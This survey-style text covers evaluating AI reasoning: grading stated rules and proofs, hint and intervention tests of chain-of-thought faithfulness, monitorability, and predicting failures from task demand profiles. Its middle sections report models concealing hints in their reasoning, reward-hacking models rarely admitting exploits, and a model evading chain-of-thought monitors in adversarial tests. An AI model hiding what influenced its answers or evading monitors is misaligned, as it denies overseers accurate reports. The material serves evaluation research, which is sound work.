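Evaluators can often tell which of two rules a model used by testing it on inputs where the rules give different answers. If the rules use colour numbers, changing the numbers is enough. Beger and colleagues tried something similar with a newer model, GPT-5.2, by replacing each digit with a symbol such as "&" or "@". Its accuracy on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks (the original ARC) fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to about 15%, averaged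 over two runs. The symbols carry the same information as the digits, so the drop suggests that the model depended on the usual encoding. However, the symbols may also be harder for a language model to process, and Beger and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary.

### Full proofs instead of final answers

Mathematics has a clearer standard for reasons. An unexpected proof earns full marks if it is valid, because a valid proof guarantees its conclusion, whereas a rule that fits three demonstrations may still fail on the fourth grid. The proof can also be checked on its own, whether or not the model found the answer that way.

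Most mathematics benchmarks grade only the final answer, which a program can check. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a correct answer came with a valid proof. The researchers took problems from contests that ask for a final answer, kept the solutions in which a model had answered correctly, and had people with experience of olympiad-level competition judge the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy. When the proof also had to be valid, Gemini lost only 8% of its accuracy, while o3 lost almost 30% and fell to 59.5%. Someone choosing between Gemini and o3 to check students' work could not have seen this difference from the final answers alone.

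Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, found an even larger gap on 200 new inequality problems. One LLM judge checked the final answer, and four others each checked for one kind of flaw: arguing from a few examples, logical gaps, unjustified approximations and calculation errors. A solution counted as correct only if it passed all five checks. Accuracy was up to 65.5 points lower than when only the answer was graded, and OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% on the stricter test.

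Part of that fall may come from the judges. The judge for calculation errors agreed with human labels only 71% of the time on a development set, and because a solution must pass every judge, their wrong rejections add up. If each of four judges independently rejected 10% of sound solutions, only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of sound solutions would pass. The low figures are good evidence that many right answers had poor support, but weaker evidence of how many.

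The best models have since improved a lot. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants must write full proofs. But models still often claim to prove false research statements, so a confident proof is not enough to show that a statement is true.

Grading the proofs has become a large part of the difficulty. GPT-5 agreed with the human labels in the Open Proof Corpus 89.3% of the time, about as often as two human judges agreed with each other. Automated graders can still fail on harder problems. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that officially entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 30 out of 42. Four of its proofs earned the full seven points, and two earned one point each. Two separate model-based evaluations had both given credit for the two weak proofs, which suggests that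 the graders missed the same errors and that adding another model as a grader might not have helped.

### Writing the categories before seeing the results

Where an evaluator draws the line between acceptable and bad reasons can decide the conclusion. If Beger and colleagues had counted the 76 unintended rules behind o3's correct answers as acceptable, the share of its correct answers with a bad rule would have been 6% instead of 27%. An evaluator who draws the line after seeing the results can easily favor the expected finding, even without meaning to.

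The first step is to write down the intended reason for every task before running any system. ConceptARC's designers had supplied theirs. In mathematics, the human graders in *Beyond Benchmarks* wrote a marking scheme for each problem of a 2025 university competition before they graded any solutions. The evaluator can then turn the classes into questions that a grader answers in a fixed order. For ConceptARC they might be:

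1. Is the rule clear enough to apply? If not, label it unclear.
2. Does it produce the right grid for every demonstration? If not, label it incorrect.
3. Would it still agree with the designers' rule if irrelevant features changed, such as the colours? If so, label it intended, and otherwise unintended.

In the example with the top and bottom objects, o3's rule fails at the second question and Gemini's at the third. The list of irrelevant features for that puzzle would also include object size. The list for a puzzle about size would not, so the evaluator has to write the list for each task.

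Graders also have to decide how to treat borderline cases, such as ConceptARC rules that came close to the intended idea but added an irrelevant condition. In proof grading, Dekoninck and colleagues accepted any proof that would earn at least five of seven points, so a small, easily corrected slip did not matter. The grading prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) requires all seven. Both standards are defensible, but because the same proof could pass one and fail the other, their scores aren't directly comparable. A good rubric also covers cases that graders would otherwise argue about. One in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) gives full marks to a complete proof even if the solution also contains abandoned wrong attempts.

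Nobody can foresee every such case, so the evaluator should try the categories on a pilot set that won't count towards the result. In the pilot for the Open Proof Corpus, four experienced judges graded about 300 proofs, and a second judge graded around 35% of them. The team then clarified the instructions wherever the judges had found them ambiguous. If a definition has to change after the real grading begins, the evaluator should regrade the earlier answers under the new one.

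Over the whole project, two judges graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those. If each judge errs independently with probability p, then

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

which gives p ≈ 5%. Most of the disagreements came from errors that one judge had overlooked, and clearer instructions could not have prevented those. For important results, a second grader is therefore still useful after the categories are settled.

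Graders should not know which system wrote a reason. Where possible, they should also not know whether the answer was right, since a correct answer can make a weak reason look better. Hiding the system's name may not be enough with ConceptARC, because people tend to write about shapes and objects while models write more about cells, rows and values. A model should not grade its own reasons. Dekoninck and colleagues tested four models as judges, and three judged their own proofs less accurately than those of other models.

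The plan should also specify how to count unclear reasons, since that choice alone moved the human figure from 7% to 9%. It should also require a reason for every answer, including wrong ones. In the original ConceptARC study, people gave their rule only after they had solved the task, so we can't tell how many of those who failed had the right idea.

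## Checking whether a stated reason is the real one

An evaluator who grades a stated reason learns about the system only if the system used that reason. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. For example, a model asked why it chose option B might write a convincing paragraph of chemistry even though it chose B because the prompt mentioned that a professor favoured it.

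It also matters when the model gives the reason. A reason given after the answer can't have influenced that answer, though it may still be accurate. A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, could have influenced the answer because the model continues from its own text. But *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that writing the reasoning first doesn't mean it caused the answer. The conclusion may have been inevitable before the first step, in which case the paper calls the reasoning post-hoc.

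### Does the stated rule give the output?

A quick check is to apply the stated rule to the input without looking at the system's output, then compare the result with that output. Beger and colleagues ran this kind of consistency test on ConceptARC and found that the rules and grids matched in over 90% of cases. A wrong rule also passes if it leads to the same wrong grid that the system produced.

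If the output doesn't match the stated rule, the model either used something else or misapplied the rule. A match is weaker evidence, because several rules can produce the same output. On multiple-choice questions, a match is very weak evidence, because a model can argue for any of the options.

### The hint test

In a hint test, the evaluator plants a possible reason and checks whether the model reports it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this procedure:

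1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer and its reasoning.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes it is correct.
3. Count the hint as influential only if the model changed its answer to the hinted option.
4. In those cases only, check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the number of influenced cases with an acknowledgement, divided by the number of influenced cases. Invented counts for 500 questions show why the other cases don't belong in the denominator:

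| After the hint, the model | Questions | Reasoning mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| switched to the hinted option | 100 | 30 |
| did anything else | 400 | 150 |

The model mentioned the hint on 30 of the 100 questions where it switched its answer, so the rate is 30%. Dividing all the mentions by all the questions would give 180/500 = 36%, but the 150 extra mentions come from cases where the hint didn't change the model's answer, often because the model considered and rejected it. Dividing 30 by 500 would give 6%, but this counts the 400 questions where the hint had no influence as failures to disclose one. A model that is harder to influence might switch on only 20 questions and mention the hint on 6 of them. It discloses the hint's influence at the same 30% rate, but dividing by 500 would give 1.2%.

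An evaluator may also want to know how often the hint sways the model without any acknowledgement, which is 70/500 = 14% for the first model and 14/500 = 2.8% for the second. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) calculates a similar figure by multiplying the share of answers that follow a cue by the share of those answers that don't report the decision to follow it (0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14).

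Some switches would have happened without the hint, because models don't always give the same answer twice. Suppose the model switches to the same wrong option on 10 of the 500 questions when asked again without the hint. Then the hint probably caused only about 90 of the 100 switches, and the corrected rate is 0.30/0.90 ≈ 33%, assuming all 30 acknowledgements come from those 90 switches. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) applies a correction of this form to each question and averages only over questions where the intervention had an effect.

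### Results from 2023 to 2026

The hint test goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). Young recounts that they added biasing features to prompts, for example by arranging the worked examples so that the correct answer was always in the same position. This changed the models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations didn't mention the features.

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The models learned to use the exploit but mentioned it in under 2% of cases.

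Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 35,856 hinted runs, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. The kind of hint also made a large difference:

| What the hint claims | Acknowledged when influential |
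|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These figures come from the reasoning the models write before they answer. A rougher keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. An evaluator who sees only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgements.

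DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its 2025 figure. The increase may not reflect greater honesty, because Young's hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and a different judge decided what counted as an acknowledgement. Young found in a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), that the judging method alone can make a large difference. On the same cases, the overall rate was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge and 82.6% when a keyword search backed up by three LLM judges was used. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by one method and seventh by the other.

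Much of this gap comes from the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it. The keyword search accepted any phrase like "the professor believes", whereas Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For the professor hint, 883 cases passed the keyword search but failed Claude's check, and only 2 failed the keyword search but passed Claude's check. Evaluators therefore need to decide whether they are measuring mentions of a hint or reliance on it, and they can't compare rates between studies that used different judges.

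Gema and colleagues use the stricter meaning and count only reasoning that states a decision to tailor the answer. They gave 15 open-weight models the same cue either in the user's message or as a tool result, because an agent may learn about a user's preferences from an email or browser history that a tool returns. Some cues stated the preference directly, while others left the model to infer it.

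Every model reported its decision less often when the cue came through a tool instead of the user's message, and also when it had to infer the preference. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close this gap. The absolute rates are less certain, because the answers followed the cue only 43% to 58% of the time and, with two sides to choose from, some may have matched the preference by chance. Still, a hint test with cues in the user's message could easily make an agent look more open than it is when it reads files and emails.

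### Editing the reasoning

A hint test covers one planted influence, while an intervention test checks whether the answer depends on the written reasoning at all. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the reasoning was probably post-hoc.

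In one example, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, and the model then calculated 6%. The options didn't include 6%, and the model chose 4.67% instead of its original 7.2%. Its answer to this question clearly depended on the written calculation.

How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied widely between tasks. The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions. Without reasoning, the model got 96% of the easiest science set right but only 28% of the algebra problems.

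Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning might help in a way readers can't see. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no improvement over answering directly, so the benefit didn't come simply from having more text to process. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference to performance, which suggests the model hadn't encoded information in the exact wording. These results are for one 2023 model and may not hold for current ones.

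Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a larger version with three small models. They took correctly answered questions, corrupted one step and made the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, the corrupted step led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school maths problems, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on difficult reasoning tasks. The kinds of mistake differed between these sets, but the contrast was even larger when they compared only numerical mistakes, with 64.5% on multistep arithmetic from the difficult set. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) found a related pattern across languages. On knowledge questions, inserted mistakes had more effect in languages with less training text, where models presumably know less and have to rely more on what they write.

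When a mistake doesn't change the model's answer, the model may have ignored the mistake or noticed and corrected it. Jia and Mu had a language model sort such cases, and the share it labelled "ignored" ranged from 4% to 89% depending on its instructions. The share of wrong answers didn't depend on those instructions, so it is safer to report.

The test also can't show that the reasoning is complete. An answer may depend on every written step even if the model leaves out why it took those steps. A hint might lead the model to recall only facts that favour the professor's option, and it would then reason from those facts without mentioning the professor.

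### Is silence a false explanation or an incomplete one?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with false ones. No short text can describe everything that happens inside a model, so an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false. In their hint tests on three small models, the reasoning omitted the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the hint influenced the answer. They then tested whether making a model forget a single reasoning step would change its answer. For one of the models, it did for at least one step in at least half of the explanations that omitted the hint and could be tested. They also found that part of the hint's effect on the answer came through the written reasoning, even when the model never mentioned the hint.

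This is a good reason not to dismiss a chain of thought as decoration, but for an evaluator who wants to know whether the hint mattered, an incomplete explanation is as misleading as a false one. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) goes further and argues that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability.

Zaman and Srivastava's other evidence is weaker. When they sampled 16 explanations per question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to almost 90% for one model. But a model that mentions the professor in only 13% of its explanations would reach about the same figure, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. An evaluator usually has only one explanation, which for such a model would have a 13% chance of mentioning the professor. For hints placed in metadata or visual markers, extra samples hardly raised the chance of a mention.

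### When the model has to write its reasoning down

A more useful reply to the pessimistic results is that the hints were too easy. A model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything about it, so the omission is unsurprising. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) examines whether a model's reasoning, even if incomplete, contains enough information to monitor the model in practice.

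METR gave three models maths problems that they had failed in all 10 attempts, along with a clue to each answer. The answers were whole numbers that would be hard to guess, so a correct answer meant the model had almost certainly used the clue. Some of the 131 clues were hard to decode; one gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. To find out which clues required written reasoning, METR also had the models decode them without writing out any reasoning.

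In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing out their reasoning, METR found only three where a model plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than the one in most hint tests, because a model passes if it openly works through a sum such as 7 + 8 × 2, even if it gives a false account of where the sum came from. Under the stricter standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models remained unreliable even on hard clues.

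An LLM judge that read the reasoning without seeing the clue still caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest runs. That is very good, but if a model used a clue in only 1% of its answers, about four in five flags would be false alarms. METR also had to use a somewhat unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, which may have made them more open about using them.

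In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), Dhoot found a similar contrast across 11 models. When the hint was simple, models followed it without mentioning it more often than they chose the same wrong option without the hint. The gap ranged from 3 percentage points (GPT-OSS-120B) to 38 (GPT-5.5). When the hint took some arithmetic to decode, the gap was at most 5 points. Dhoot notes that some models may have been unable to decode the harder hint, or less inclined to follow it.

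Whether a task requires written reasoning also depends on the model. Most of the models needed it to multiply large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. An evaluator therefore can't assume, without testing, that a newer model needs written reasoning for a task because an older one did. Dhoot found that models usually wrote out their decoding even when they didn't need to, but training could change that.

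### Monitorability and GPT-6 Astra

METR measured what researchers call monitorability, which is how well someone reading a model's reasoning can detect the behaviour they are looking for. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes three ways to test it. The evaluator can change the input and check whether a monitor recognises the effect. They can also set problems with a known list of possible solution methods and have the monitor identify the one used. The third option is to set questions whose answers have a known property and look for signs that the model exploited it.

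Monitorability can fall from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable broadly released model, is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card describes the decrease as substantial and reports it across most output lengths. Longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, but a decrease across most lengths makes it less likely that Astra is harder to monitor only because it writes less.

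The evidence comes largely from adversarial tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and the model sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning concealed in ordinary-looking text, and it considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall. It still concluded that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

The decrease also makes other results harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how often the model reasons about how it will be graded, and a later revision stresses that this covers only what the model writes down. If such a count falls between two models, the newer one may be thinking about grading less or only writing about it less.

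### What an admission and a silence are worth

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model used a shortcut on a question, and a 1% chance that it would say it had used one if it hadn't. The table applies Bayes' rule to three rates of honest admission. The 30% rate is from the invented hint test, and the 99% rate roughly fits METR's runs with difficult clues if showing the steps counts as an admission.

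| How often the model admits a shortcut it used | Chance it used one, after an admission | Chance it used one, after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 41% |
| 90% | 99% | 9% |
| 99% | 99% | 1% |

In every row, a shortcut mentioned in the reasoning is strong evidence that the model took it. If a model's reasoning mentions 30% of the shortcuts it takes, finding no mention lowers the estimated probability of a shortcut only from 50% to 41%. The lack of a mention is strong evidence of a clean answer only when the reasoning would almost certainly have included the shortcut. An evaluator who finds a copied answer mentioned in the reasoning can usually treat that pass as unearned, but can't treat the other passes as earned because their reasoning looks clean.

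An admission is evidence this strong only if false admissions are rare. If the judge counts every mention of a hint as an admission, even when the model then solves the problem itself, the rate of false admissions might be 10% instead of 1%. An admission in the first row would then mean a 75% chance that the model used the shortcut. For an important verdict, the evaluator should rerun the question without the suspected cue, several times if the answers vary.

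To interpret a model's silence about a shortcut, the evaluator needs to know how often the same model admits using a similar shortcut when it does use one. They can measure this with a hint test that delivers the cue in the same way, for example in a file that the agent opens, and has the same judge read the same kind of text. If the developer hides part of the reasoning, the evaluator may miss an admission that the model wrote there. Collecting more silent answers doesn't necessarily help, because a model that never mentions a certain kind of cue will leave it out every time.

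## Explaining patterns of success and failure across many tasks

An explanation of one answer or one failed run helps an evaluator judge that answer or fix that fault. Someone deciding where to use a system needs to know which kinds of task it tends to fail, and an average score helps little with that. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, but anyone using that figure alone to estimate its chance of solving a problem would give the same estimate for the easiest problem as for the hardest.

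An evaluator can find a pattern by deciding in advance which features of a task might matter, rating every task on them, and comparing the ratings with the results. Alternatively, a program can search the results for groups of tasks that the system fails.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on 18 scales before testing 15 language models on them. Wang and colleagues (2023), several of whom also worked on this study, had called for this kind of evaluation by underlying abilities. *Nature* published the study under the same title in 2026, with almost identical predictive results and new tests in the supplement that bear on some of the method's weak points (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026).

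### Rating what a task demands

A demand profile records how much of each ability a task requires. It uses the same scales as a system's ability profile, so an evaluator can compare the two directly.

| Type of scale | What the scales cover |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities (11 scales) | Attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, abstraction, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one knows, understanding other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning |
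| Knowledge (5 scales) | Natural, applied, formal and social sciences, and everyday knowledge |
| Other sources of difficulty (2 scales) | Atypicality (how unlikely it is that the question has appeared elsewhere) and volume (how long a competent person would need) |

The last two scales account for things that make a question easy or hard but are unrelated to the ability under test. A familiar question may be easy because the model has memorised it. Ten simple additions marked as one question are harder to get right than a single addition, although every addition requires the same arithmetic. A separate rating, unguessability, measures the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

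Each of the 18 scales runs from 0, for tasks that don't need the ability, to 5, which also covers anything harder. A rubric describes each level and gives three example questions for it. In the Sally–Anne test, for instance, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

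Zhou and colleagues tried to make the scales comparable by setting the levels so that roughly one person in 10^(l−1) could answer a question at level l. Level 4 should therefore mean about one person in 1,000 on every scale. They based the levels on education statistics and judgement. Their own example, the Sally–Anne test, doesn't fit the rule, since most schoolchildren pass it. A 4 for understanding other minds may therefore be less demanding than a 4 for natural science.

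GPT-4o did the rating. It received one rubric and one question at a time, reasoned step by step and gave a whole number, which produced 18 × 16,108 = 289,944 ratings. To check them, five of the study's authors rated 50 questions per scale, with three people on each question. If their ratings differed by two levels or more, they discussed the question until they agreed, and otherwise the majority decided. GPT-4o's agreement with the result averaged 0.86 on an index called r_WG, compared with 0.83 among the people before they conferred. The index is

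r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings) / (variance of random ratings)

and researchers usually regard 0.7 as good. On a six-level scale, random ratings have a variance of (6² − 1)/12 ≈ 2.92. Two ratings that are one level apart have a variance of 0.5, which gives 1 − 0.5/2.92 ≈ 0.83. An average of 0.86 is therefore compatible with GPT-4o being a level off on many questions. Such errors partly cancel out over thousands of questions, but they matter for a prediction about a single one. Raters who had no part in the study might also agree less.

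The ratings don't depend much on using GPT-4o. In the supplement, average agreement was 0.83 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.74 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

### Reading an ability level from a curve

To measure one ability, the evaluator plots the system's success rate at each level of demand for it. A question that needs little natural science may still be hard for another reason, so Zhou and colleagues include a question at level l of an ability's curve only if none of its other ratings is higher than l. For example, one question was rated 5 for applied science, 4 for natural science and 3 for logical reasoning, so it counts only towards the applied-science curve.

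They then fit a logistic curve to the success rates:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

where d is the demand level and k sets how steeply success falls as demand rises. When d equals a, the probability is exactly 50%, and this point is the system's ability level. Llama 3.1 405B has a level of 4.3 for natural science. If k were 1, it would answer about 79% of the questions at level 3 and 33% of those at level 5. An ability level of 4.3 therefore doesn't mean that the model can reliably answer questions up to that level.

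In practice, Zhou and colleagues calculate the ability level as the area under the curve from d = 0 onwards, so that it can't be negative. For the curve above, this area is

(1/k) × ln(1 + e^(ka))

With k = 1 and a = 4.3, the result is 4.31, so the two definitions give nearly the same value. For a weak system with a = 1, the result is 1.31, which makes the system look somewhat better than it is.

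An ability level is more stable than a score when the mix of easy and hard questions changes. Llama 3.1 405B correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 questions on its natural-science curve. If a benchmark designer added 500 copies of each of the 699 questions at level 5, the score would fall below 40%. The ability level would stay at 4.3, because the success rate at each level would not change.

Ability levels above 5 are less certain because the question ratings stop at 5. Some of the strongest models still succeed often on the hardest questions, so their curves have to extend beyond the data. Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point where success is zero at level 20, and give it half of the total weight in the fit. An ability level of 7 therefore depends partly on a guess about questions harder than any in the data.

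### Comparing abilities with demands

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a system that has four abilities at levels (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task that demands (0, 4, 1, 0). Subtracting the demands from the abilities gives

(1, 2, 4, 2) − (0, 4, 1, 0) = (1, −2, 3, 2)

The system exceeds the task's demands on three abilities, but its second ability is at level 2 and the task requires level 4. We therefore predict that the system will fail and explain that its second ability is too low. With k = 1, its probability of success is 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 12%. Raising the ability to 4 or lowering the demand to 2 would increase this probability to 50%.

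The explanation assumes that strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. That isn't obvious, and in the supplement Zhou and colleagues tested a formula that lets strengths compensate in part. It works out a probability for each ability from the difference between ability and demand, and then takes a kind of average of the probabilities:

S = [ (1/n) × Σ pᵢ^r ]^(1/r)

The full version also includes the chance of guessing correctly. Of the three values of r that they report, 0.25 was best at separating successes from failures. Applied to the four abilities above, it gives

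[ (0.731^0.25 + 0.119^0.25 + 0.953^0.25 + 0.881^0.25) / 4 ]⁴ ≈ 0.57

or 57%, which is no longer a prediction of failure. The profiles alone therefore don't settle the question. The evaluator also needs to know how the abilities combine, and this may differ between tasks.

### Training a predictor

A predictor can learn from the results how the demands combine. Zhou and colleagues trained one for each model, using a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. It takes a question's 18 demand ratings and its unguessability, and estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly. Training takes about four seconds per model once the ratings exist.

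They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. For comparison, they trained predictors on the text of the questions, and the supplement adds predictors with fewer or simpler ratings. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

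| What the predictor uses | New questions from known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One overall difficulty rating from GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Question text, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
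| Question text, averaged word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On questions like those in the training data, the ratings predict no better than a fine-tuned language model. They outperform the text predictors on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the one based on word vectors does no better than guessing. The text predictors probably learn what a particular benchmark's questions look like, which doesn't help on a different benchmark.

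The predicted probabilities are also close to the actual success rates. The average gap is about 1 percentage point on known tasks and 4 on new benchmarks, where the fine-tuned model's gap is 12. A company could use such a predictor to send difficult questions to a stronger model or to a person.

The predictions are worse for reasoning models. For GPT-4o, AUROC fell from 0.88 on known tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, but for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low figures for strong models partly to a shortage of very hard questions, and propose a second rubric that divides the questions now rated 5 into further levels. Models released since then are much stronger than o1, so the same questions would probably be even less useful for predicting where they fail.

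### What the profiles showed about benchmarks and models

The demand profiles also show what a benchmark measures before anyone runs a system on it. Zhou and colleagues checked benchmarks for two faults. A benchmark lacks sensitivity if it doesn't cover a range of levels of the ability it claims to measure, and it lacks specificity if it also makes substantial demands on other abilities.

Some benchmarks demand abilities they aren't meant to test, and others cover too narrow a range of demands. The Civil Service Examination benchmark is supposed to test logical reasoning, but its questions also require a good deal of almost every other ability except spatial reasoning and verbal expression, so a low score could have many causes. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time (TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA) have too narrow a range of demands to measure gradual improvement. Across all 20 benchmarks,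 most questions required no understanding of other minds and no spatial reasoning.

The third row of the table shows that familiarity, length and ease of guessing alone predict success on known tasks with an AUROC of 0.74, even though no benchmark in the set is meant to measure them. Some of this predictive power may be indirect, because long and unusual questions also tend to require more reasoning.

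The models' knowledge depended mostly on their size. The reasoning models had higher levels in logical and quantitative reasoning, identifying relevant information, and understanding other minds, though the last finding rests on only about 300 questions. In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model was little better than the second-largest on nearly every scale, a pattern that scores near 100% could easily have hidden.

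Running all 16,108 questions may be impractical for a slow system or an early version. Zhou and colleagues obtained similar profiles with 6,179 questions, after removing most of those whose demands duplicated those of others.

### Deriving a logical description

Rating scales can only reveal patterns that their designers anticipated. A computer can instead search for a description that separates the tasks a system passes from those it fails. *Explainable Benchmarking through the Lense of Concept Learning* does this for systems that answer questions from a knowledge graph, a database of facts about people, places and other things. The method has three steps:

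1. Record facts about each question in a structured form, such as its length, its question word, the type of answer it has and the entities involved.
2. Split the questions into those the system answered well and those it didn't.
3. Search for a logical expression that is true of one group and false of the other.

Suppose a system is good at geography and poor at everything else. The search might return ∃hasIriAnswer.Place, which means "has at least one answer that is a place". A program can turn this into the sentence "The system can answer questions that have places as answers". To describe failures, the evaluator swaps the two groups.

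Real results rarely fit an expression exactly, so the search looks for the expression with the highest F1 score. Suppose a system answers 40 questions well. An expression that matches 36 of them, misses four and wrongly includes nine others has an F1 score of 0.85, so it is a good summary.

The number of possible expressions is infinite. The paper's search algorithm, PruneCEL, starts with an expression that matches everything and makes it more specific step by step. Before each step it queries the database, so it never creates an expression that matches no questions. In the experiments, its F1 score was up to 0.55 higher than that of existing algorithms. The study in which 41 people used the explanations to predict a system's behaviour suggests that the explanations were also useful to readers.

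A logical description is easy to check, because anyone can apply it to every question and count the exceptions. But the search for one can use only facts that someone has recorded. If a system fails on ambiguous questions and the database has no entry for ambiguity, the search will return whatever recorded feature correlates with ambiguity.

### Grouping failures under natural-language descriptions

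Language models can supply descriptions without a prepared database. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to help build a tree of capabilities. The model first describes the capability that each question tests. An algorithm then groups questions that test similar capabilities and divides each group into smaller ones, and the model names every group. For example, a mathematics group might divide into algebra and geometry, and geometry into narrower skills. The evaluator can then calculate the system's success rate for each group and list the groups where it is clearly low.

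Zeng and colleagues tested whether the list was useful by collecting new training data aimed at the weaknesses on it. The new data improved the models more than data chosen in other ways. This is good evidence that the groups were related to real weaknesses, since a list of chance findings would be unlikely to help.

Slice discovery starts from a model's errors and searches for slices, which are sets of inputs that share a feature and on which the model does badly, such as X-rays from one type of machine. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) represents images and phrases as points in the same space, so that an image lies close to phrases that describe it. It then clusters similar images on which the model makes similar errors, and names each cluster with a nearby phrase.

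The Domino paper tested its method on 1,235 cases in which the slice of data that a model failed on was already known. Domino found the slice in 36% of these cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and generated its exact name in 35%. The test used models from 2022, and newer ones may do better. Still, the method missed most of the slices, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a system has no systematic weakness.

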